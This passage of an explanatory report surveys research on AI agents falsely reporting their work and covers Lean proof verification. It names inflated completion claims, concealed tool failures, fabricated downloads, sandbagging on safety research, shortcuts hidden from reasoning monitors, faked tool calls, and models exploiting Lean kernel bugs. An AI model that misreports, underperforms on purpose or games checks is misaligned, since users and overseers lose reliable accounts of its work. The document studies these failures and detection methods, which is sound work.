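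An agent can open a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. In those reports it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that didn't. The model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

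In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to divide the work among subagents or forbade it. With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them, and the agents found 70% of the defects instead of 50%. A larger share of the incomplete reviews misled the user when agents used subagents (94%, compared with 81%), but the number of misleading reports was lower (183, compared with 276) because far more reviews were complete.

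These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably lead to overclaims. Five tasks chosen this way can't provide a rate for agents' reports in general.

OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, which OverclaimBench doesn't include.

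### When the task is impossible

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 deliberately impossible tasks. Each task depended on a file the agent couldn't read, a file that didn't contain the answer, or a document the agent couldn't download. An honest agent would report the problem or disclose that it had used something else.

When the file-reading tool was broken, 27.5% of GPT-4.1's responses gave an answer without mentioning the failure, the lowest rate of any model. For Kimi K2, the rate was 97.5%. In another set of tasks, the folder also contained a readable file with a similar name, and 90% of the time GLM-4.5 took its answer from that file without telling the user. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it, and reported a successful download. A check that the file exists would pass, but the log would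 contain no record of a successful download.

These percentages show what agents did when they couldn't succeed, so they don't indicate how often users will meet a false report. The set-up also encouraged some of the behaviour. Some tasks required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment much more common. If the user accepts only A, B, C or D, an agent has little room to explain that it couldn't open the file.

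### Signs of a false report inside the model

In October 2026, Xu, Song and colleagues, in *MCAIR*, tested whether they could detect a false report from a model's internal activity. They used the same impossible tasks and similar ones that could be completed. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Xu and colleagues recorded these numbers at every step of 3,210 runs by three small open models. In 940 of those runs, the model falsely reported that it had completed the task. The researchers then trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict from the numbers which runs ended in a false report.

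The probe gave a randomly chosen false run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The best model judge did so 83% to 84% of the time, even though some of the judges could read the whole record. On average, the probe already scored false runs higher than honest ones before the agent wrote its report, so a system could intervene early.

Xu and colleagues told the agent to re-examine its evidence whenever the probe's score was high. Under instructions that urged the agent not to give up, this reduced false reports from 81% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 18% for Gemma 3. Replacing that pressure with a request for honesty, without any probe, reduced the rates to 33% for Qwen3-8B and 38% for Gemma 3. The study mainly compared the probe with different instructions rather than with asking every agent to re-examine its work, so it is hard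 to tell how much of the improvement came from using the probe to decide when to ask.

All the false reports came from impossible tasks, while the honest runs included some where everything worked. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise a task that was going badly. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial models don't have.

### Claims of success and the final state

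In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined tasks that agents could complete but sometimes didn't. Most of the data came from simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Software compared the final state of each simulation with the correct one, so a refund counted only if it was in the database. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the final state is incorrect.

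Out of 9,876 conversations with eight models, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent's last message claimed success. These are only 6% of all the conversations, because most conversations succeeded. A user who has just received a claim of success needs a third figure, the share of such claims that are false. If every agent that succeeded also claimed success, this was

616 / (616 + 8,146) = 7%

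The same data therefore give 36%, 6% or 7%, depending on the question. The models also differed greatly, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and shop simulations, but only 3% in the phone company simulation. There, the simulated customer could check the phone's state independently, which might have made the agents less likely to claim success falsely. However, only that simulation allowed such a check, and it differed from the other two in other ways.

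Advani also used AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps. Some agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were much older, from the time of GPT-4o. Advani left out two agent designs that write "success" whatever happens, which lowered the figure, and 3,120 runs that stopped without writing anything, which raised it.

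Reading the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. No model judge scored above 0.65 in the customer-service simulations, where guessing scores 0.5, because confident closing words swayed the judges. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks. When each could send 10% of conversations to a human reviewer, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it did worse when Advani moved it from the airline to the shop or vice versa, because it had learned the phrases typical of one business.

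### Letting software track progress

Many agent systems stop when the model reports that it has finished, so a false report can end the work before the task is complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to raise a phone's connection speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the task done at 27.5, and the system stopped.

Agents in the phone-company simulation were told to end each message with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Separate software replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and determined the true stage before reading the tag. It couldn't distinguish gathering information from being ready to act, so it accepted either tag for both stages.

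GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the right stage at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time partway through the task. Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82% to 90% of the wrong reports named an earlier stage, so the agents usually understated their progress. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes partway through but reported the right stage only 48% of the time once the task was complete.

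That result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a corrected check. Under the strict rules, the model scored zero at every stage because it wrapped its messages in a format that the checking program didn't recognise. Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and checked the tags again. A user who relied on the first result would have rejected hundreds of correct reports.

The meaning of "completed" can also be unclear. In a set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. Premature claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to finished. Some of these claims may have referred only to the agent's own part of the task.

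Wang and colleagues used software to score agents' progress reports, but a system can also do without the reports. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system in which agents write and improve programs. Each task on the system's list changes status only when the surrounding software registers an event. When an agent stops, the software checks its log of attempts and marks the task "completed" if a separate evaluator has judged any attempt successful. Otherwise it marks the task "failed", whatever the agent reports. The software also reads every score from the evaluator's own file, so an agent can't get a score recorded just by reporting it.

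In such a system a false claim of completion has no effect on what happens next. The user instead depends on the evaluator, which may still be open to reward hacking. Someone also has to write the tracking rules for each kind of task, which is probably why so many systems rely on the model's own report.

### Reports in real development work

In benchmarks, researchers usually know the correct final state or have planted the defects themselves. Yang and colleagues had no known final state or planted defects to check against when they studied real sessions between developers and coding agents in November 2026. They took one report from each of 435 sessions. One researcher labeled every claim by comparing it with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

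The study labels a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records establish, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The researchers didn't label a claim unfaithful if they couldn't settle it, which lowers the reported rate. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and work that a developer abandoned may have left no log. The 37.24% is thus a careful count for one group of early users, and companies with private code may see a different rate.

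An agent's report can be false even when its tests have passed. In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request took its code from a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main project. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried a different branch name, which didn't help, and then found that it had been using the wrong copy. It uploaded the work to the right one and confirmed that the pull request had updated.

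The tests had passed and the upload had succeeded, so rerunning the tests would not have shown that the agent's main claim was false. Looking at the pull request was enough to disprove it.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 unfaithful claims into types. In 69% of them the agent had overstated its success, for example by reporting that a feature worked when only part of it did. These claims came from conversations in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error, not from the 435 reports. Users tend to notice a feature that doesn't work but rarely notice that an agent skipped forty files, so the sample probably contains too few claims of the kind OverclaimBench measures.

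After challenging an error, users sent 4.3 more messages on average, and the agent spent about 13 minutes trying to correct it. Half of the cases took less than 6 minutes.

### A detector that reads the record

Yang and colleagues built a model judge, FaithDetector, to find unfaithful claims before a user relies on them. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the taxonomy, to list the claims in a report, compare each with the record, and cite evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, against a baseline in which the same model simply looked for unfaithful claims.

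FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. The baseline found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. A common way to combine the two percentages is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is the share of problems found. This gives FaithDetector 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%, and the average of the two is the published score of 93.06%. The baseline scored 80.42%.

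For a user, the more useful figure is the share of unflagged claims that are unfaithful. The published scores imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, about 3% were unfaithful, compared with 10% for the baseline. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the difference and the baseline didn't.

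This result is much better than that of Advani's judges, but the two tests aren't comparable. FaithDetector uses a far newer model, and it was scored against a human reading of the same record. Neither the researchers nor the detector could restart the original software to see whether it worked. If a record made a false claim look well supported, both could have accepted it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

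### What users complain about

Larger studies of real use depend on users noticing a problem. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and counted a failure only where the developer had objected. According to Smyth and colleagues, 22.58% of these failures were inaccurate reports by agents about their own work. This is a share of complaints, not of all sessions or reports, and it leaves out false reports that nobody caught. Tang, Chen and colleagues also found that this share grew over time while failures as a whole became less frequent. False reports could also have become less frequent, but more slowly than other failures.

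*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit posts about AI agents rather than records of their sessions. In 163,487 posts, a model found 6,623 descriptions of failures, 679 of which (about 10%) concerned agents that misreported their actions. In one case, an agent reported finishing changes to 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them was unchanged.

People choose what to post on Reddit, and Mittal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They described the 23 types of failure in their study to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had met. The answers had almost no correlation with how often each type came up on Reddit. Users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people judged each type, so the result for any one type is rough. Still, the 10% can't be used to estimate how common false reports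 are, and it may well leave out the most harmful ones.

### Poor work that the agent doesn't disclose

A report can also mislead when the agent tries less hard than it could. The log and the report then agree, because both show a weak attempt.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown practically no difference.

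OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The comparison revealed it because the tasks differed only in their stated purpose, so difficulty couldn't explain the gap. But the method gives an average over many tasks, so it can't identify the individual reports in which an agent concealed a lack of effort. With only one login to repair, the owner of the web shop has nothing to compare the agent's attempt with.

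The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about its tasks, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

Training can also make a model less open about what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have made the training look more effective than it was.

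Smyth and colleagues suspect that ordinary training puts similar pressure on final reports. If raters prefer reports in which the agent claims a full review to those in which it admits a gap, training penalises the admission. They didn't test this explanation.

### Which false claims would a log expose?

The false and unsupported claims in these studies differ in what it would take to catch them. Some contradict a single entry in the log, or the absence of one. Others are consistent with every entry:

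| The agent's claim | What was wrong | Would a log comparison expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| It read all 240 proofs | It had opened one | Yes |
| It downloaded a document | It had written the document itself | Yes |
| 14 tasks were pending | A directory listing in the log showed ten | Yes |
| The new version was running and healthy | The health check was for the old version | Only if the comparison includes version numbers |
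| The update to the pull request was done | The work was on the wrong branch | Only if the comparison includes the pull request's source |
| A plug-in should now start normally | The test had used a stand-in for the real program | No, someone has to start it in the real program |
| One audio component caused the silence | No test had isolated that component | No, the cause needs an experiment |
| Every step of a proof had a justification | One step had none | No, the log shows only that the agent opened the file |

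Yang and colleagues' taxonomy classifies 45 of the 339 claims (13%) as misdescribing an action, a number or the result of a check. Comparing claims with logs works best for this group. Most of the others depended on what the user had asked for, how the code would behave, or which version of the work the evidence described. FaithDetector caught many of these from the record alone, but it needed a model to read and interpret the code in the record. A fixed rule can confirm that an agent pressed "upload", but not that the upload went to the right place.

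The 13% figure probably understates what log comparisons can do, because it is based on errors that users noticed. Comparisons are most valuable for claims users wouldn't think to question, such as which of 519 documents the agent read.

Comparing an agent's report with a log of its work also requires the log to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

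## Cases from machine-checked proofs and verified software

An agent can fake an entry in its own log, and its user may have nothing to check it against. A formal proof is much harder to fake, because anyone can download it and recheck every step with software its author had no control over. In November 2026, mathematicians did this for a proof far too long to read.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from those at the negative even numbers. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out.

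Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write proofs as code and a program checks each step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. The next day, the communities around Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which certifies "both the statement and the proof". The two needed different checks because a flawless proof can still prove the wrong statement.

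### From written code to a checked proof

Here is a complete Lean proof that if a equals b, then b equals a:

`theorem swap_sides (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := h.symm`

Everything before the := is the statement that b = a, given two whole numbers a and b and a proof h that a = b. The proof is the shorthand "h.symm", which a large program called the elaborator expands into a full expression that names the rule and everything the rule applies to. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that this rule turns a proof of a = b into a proof of b = a. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding its business.

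Mistakes in the elaborator do no harm as long as the kernel catches them. But Lean also lets authors extend the elaborator with programs called metaprograms, which run on the computer of whoever opens the file. A malicious metaprogram can change what the text on the screen means or tamper with the kernel running beside it. Ordinary bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The company found the bug, which was in a function that cuts up text, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

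Careful reviewers therefore export the proof first. The export is a plain file that lists every definition and every fully expanded proof and contains no executable code. Kernels written by other people can then check it, including nanoda, which is written in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. Lean (2026) hosts several more and invites anyone to submit a new one, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

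Lean's developers also provide a tool called comparator, which deals with whether the file proves the right theorem:

- someone the user trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with a placeholder where the proof should go
- comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the result
- it confirms that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge file, including every definition that the statement uses
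- it confirms that the proof relies only on permitted axioms (assumptions that nobody has to prove), and the kernel checks the export

Without the comparison of definitions, an author could define "RiemannHypothesis" as 1 + 1 = 2, prove that, and truthfully report that Lean had accepted a theorem with that name. The check on axioms is needed because an author could also assume the hypothesis as an axiom.

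### What the checks confirmed about the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". According to Xataka, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

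The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib and came from neither Alpöge nor Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it. The statement takes one line, given Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and specialists could examine it long before anyone had a proof to defend. This avoids the weakness Yin found in systems where the model under test writes the condition its answer must meet.

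Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the other checks. All 175,187 files compiled. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. This shows that people who checked the export were checking what the published code produces, not some other file that happened to pass.

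The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive a different statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This check is useful because a subtle mistake in one formal statement would probably not appear in the other.

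Sutherland ran several kernels to rule out a bug in any one of them. Nanoda accepted the full export in under 28 minutes, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November the official kernel had accepted each file separately but was still re-checking the complete export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

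Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, which is stronger evidence than a record of passing tests. These formal proofs still need an assumption from outside, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The checkers also run on ordinary hardware, which can fail. But it is hard to imagine a single fault that would affect all these programs on this particular proof, and Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at about zero.

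The five theorems that the tools matched include a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but don't cover the wider families that number theorists also study. The certificate also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. Alpöge admits to not having mastered all of it, and the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" while noting that no human understood it yet.

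According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalize the proof in Lean, compiled the code independently.

In both cases, people could rely entirely on the check and didn't have to believe anything Claude reported about its work. But the circumstances were unusually good, because both statements are famous, short and precise, and experts were eager to spend their weekend on the checking. Someone who asks an agent to write an ordinary program has no such statement available in a library.

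### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. The proof used a bug to derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. It therefore showed nothing about Collatz sequences, and the same bug could equally have "proved" the conjecture.

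In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an explanation of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When an author defines a new kind of mathematical object, the kernel builds some helper definitions from it. In certain cases the helpers left out part of the original definition, and the kernel never checked that part because it checked it only in the helpers. The elaborator would have caught the fault in ordinary Lean code, but a metaprogram had passed the definition straight to the kernel.

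Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept certain expressions without confirming the name of a type. The disproof had one of these expressions in the skipped part. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

A proof written in good faith would rarely trigger two unrelated bugs. Calculations of joint failure such as Eckhardt and Lee's assume random inputs, but an attacker can search for an input that fools both checkers. The two bugs came to light at about the same time. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that the timing was due to models having become good enough to find such bugs.

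On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn that the bug worked even against comparator, the recommended protection against dishonest proofs. Comparator had the right statement to compare with, but it relied on the faulty kernel to check the proof.

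One such case is enough to show that two separately written checkers can both accept a false proof. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody knows how many earlier attempts failed.

### One mistake in two checkers

Less than a month later, on 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 fixed a bug that is more worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker. The kernel lets people do less with a proof than with ordinary data, so it sometimes has to decide whether an expression is a proposition. When it couldn't tell whether a malformed expression was one, it assumed it wasn't and skipped a safeguard instead of rejecting the expression. The Lean 4.33.1 release notes (2026) add that nanoda, a second checker, accepted the same bad proof.

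Running up-to-date copies of both programs would have been enough to catch the Collatz disproof even before Lean was fixed, because the current nanoda would have disagreed with the kernel. It would not have been enough in August, when both programs mishandled the same proof. Separately written programs often share errors, and perhaps nanoda's author had followed the official kernel's reasoning at this point. Lean4lean had the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its code for that part was ported from the official version, but it probably didn't have the August bug. A third checker would therefore have helped in August only if it didn't have the same bug.

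The same release fixed other faults that nanoda would have caught:

| What went wrong | Fixed | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel never checked one part of some definitions (Collatz) | 28 July | An older version accepted the proof because of a different bug |
| The kernel took "can't tell" for "no" | 21 August | Accepted the same bad proof |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Rejected both known exploits |
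| A counter could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory | 21 August | Not affected |

AI models helped find several of these faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem with comparisons after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. A month earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, that bug could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe.

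Other proof assistants have had similar bugs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle, and *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq (now Rocq). The pace seems new. In about a month, Lean's developers fixed at least five ways of getting a false proof past the official kernel.

The known exploits are weak evidence that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong, because they depended on carefully constructed inputs. A mathematician is very unlikely to produce such an input by honest mistake, but a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to look for one. Proof checkers can be gamed, though Dalrymple's expectation that they will be much harder to game than tests still seems right.

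The developers now test kernels against a shared collection of good and bad proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that one experimental checker rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. Such a test shows that a checker handles known tricks, but the formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron are better evidence that a checker can handle unknown ones.

### A bet on the next false proof

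In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether Lean's experts could be fooled for long. One side wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who spend time discussing the proof take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

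The bettor who expects this to happen has worked in both cybersecurity and formal methods. The bettor's main reason is that developers have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, which software can score automatically, and such training keeps producing models that cheat. It may already have happened, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the kernel bugs because someone asked them to or because they were trying to earn a reward. The code is also hard to read, and a model can hide a small trick in an enormous proof.

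The other bettor, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating. The two disagree about how long a false proof could survive. A trick that gets past the kernel often fails some other inspection. For example, the elaborator rejects the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code and reads it back in. A proof that relies on a kernel bug also has to pass through the export file, which reviewers can examine safely because nothing in it runs. Reviewers can also search for the distinctive commands that a metaprogram needs to do anything suspicious.

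These are good reasons to expect that experts who suspect a particular proof will find the flaw, but weaker reasons to expect that anyone will suspect it. Even the Collatz case is ambiguous, because Gopinathan's bug report came three days after publication, although reviewers may have realised sooner that the disproof was a cheat. The sceptical bettor also admits to having thought less about wrong statements than about bugs. The terms of the bet favour the sceptic in one way, because the sceptic wins if a false proof is convincing enough to go unnoticed all year.

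### Proving the wrong statement

No kernel can detect a misformalization, a formal statement that doesn't mean what its informal original meant. According to MIT lecture notes, Lean can't verify that the stated proposition "is the one you meant to prove".

Suppose the owner of the web shop wants a proof that the shop never sells more than it has in stock. An agent writes this statement and proves it:

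for all natural numbers s (stock) and k (number sold), s − k ≥ 0

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction among them stops there. Selling 5 items with only 3 in stock therefore gives 0 in Lean, not the −2 that would break the rule. The statement is true for every s and k, so the owner's proof is valid but places no limit on sales. A better specification would require k ≤ s for every sale the program accepts.

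Lean doesn't flag this kind of error, because it is correctly accepting a true theorem. Comparator doesn't catch it either if the agent also wrote the challenge file.

Such errors are common even in widely used material. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a popular collection of competition problems and found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of them.

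The most prominent dispute about a translation concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof that solutions can "blow up", together with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people outside the company re-checked the code with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

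A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the code with the paper. The Lean versions of the intermediate results often impose stronger conditions than the written ones on how fast certain functions can change. One example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. A stronger assumption usually makes a result easier to prove, so the Lean proof of such a step doesn't guarantee the step as the paper states it.

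This doesn't undermine the theorem itself. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

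An announcement can also overstate a theorem. In October OpenAI reported a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and presented this as part of another famous prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem specifically excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties. Woit is a severe critic and his post is a polemic, but his objection is to how the proof was described and doesn't depend on any mistake in the Lean code. Readers have to judge it by comparing the theorem with the official problem.

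### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest mixture of checked and unchecked work is a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An internal model wrote the manuscripts, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's own repository for a figure of about 42% of the main results, while the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) gives about 45% of the papers. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

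The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

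OpenAI's reported announcement and the coverage of it don't say whether Lean had checked any of the three papers, but it probably hadn't. If a complete Lean proof of a paper's main result had existed, the result would have stood despite the sign error, and OpenAI could have corrected the text instead of withdrawing the paper. Alternatively, Lean code may have existed but proved something different from what the paper claimed. The withdrawals therefore can't count as a failure of Lean's kernel, and they are only weak evidence of what Lean would have caught.

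Three manuscripts show how an unchecked error spreads. They failed together because two of them built on the first, so counting them as three separate mistakes would exaggerate how often the model went wrong. A reader who took the two later papers as support for the first would also have been counting the same mistake three times. In Lean, a later proof can use an earlier result only in the exact form that the kernel accepted.

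Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts, considered only seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but is concerned about the part Lean hasn't checked.

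Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model, when it fails, mostly reports that it failed or mostly produces a convincing manuscript with an error such as a wrong sign.

### What Csmith found in C compilers

Proof assistants can also check software. De Moura recalls that proving a program correct used to cost about ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only for critical code such as cryptography.

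The best-known test of how much this helps comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Its most dangerous mistakes are wrong-code bugs, in which the compiler gives no warning but the translated program does something different from the original. The team used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then ran each one through several compilers and looked for any whose result differed from the rest.

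"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to compiler developers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, which comes with a Coq proof that the translated program behaves as the original does.

CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, the stage that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover at the time. Another fault was in the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof therefore allowed CompCert to generate an instruction that the processor doesn't have. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. The team found no wrong-code bugs in the proved stages, although they had found them in the corresponding stages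 of every other compiler they tested. They tried for about six years of processor time to make the development version of CompCert at the time mistranslate something, and failed.

This is much better evidence than a single success usually provides, because the testers hadn't built CompCert, were trying to break it, and used the same tool on its competitors. CompCert does less to speed up programs than the large commercial compilers, so it has fewer places to go wrong, which may account for part of the difference. The test programs were also random, so nobody had designed them to exploit a gap in CompCert's proof.

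Comparing compilers worked better than voting did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The team never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result. One likely reason is that most of these bugs were mistakes deep inside one compiler's code, whereas Knight and Leveson's students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

### An AI-written compression library

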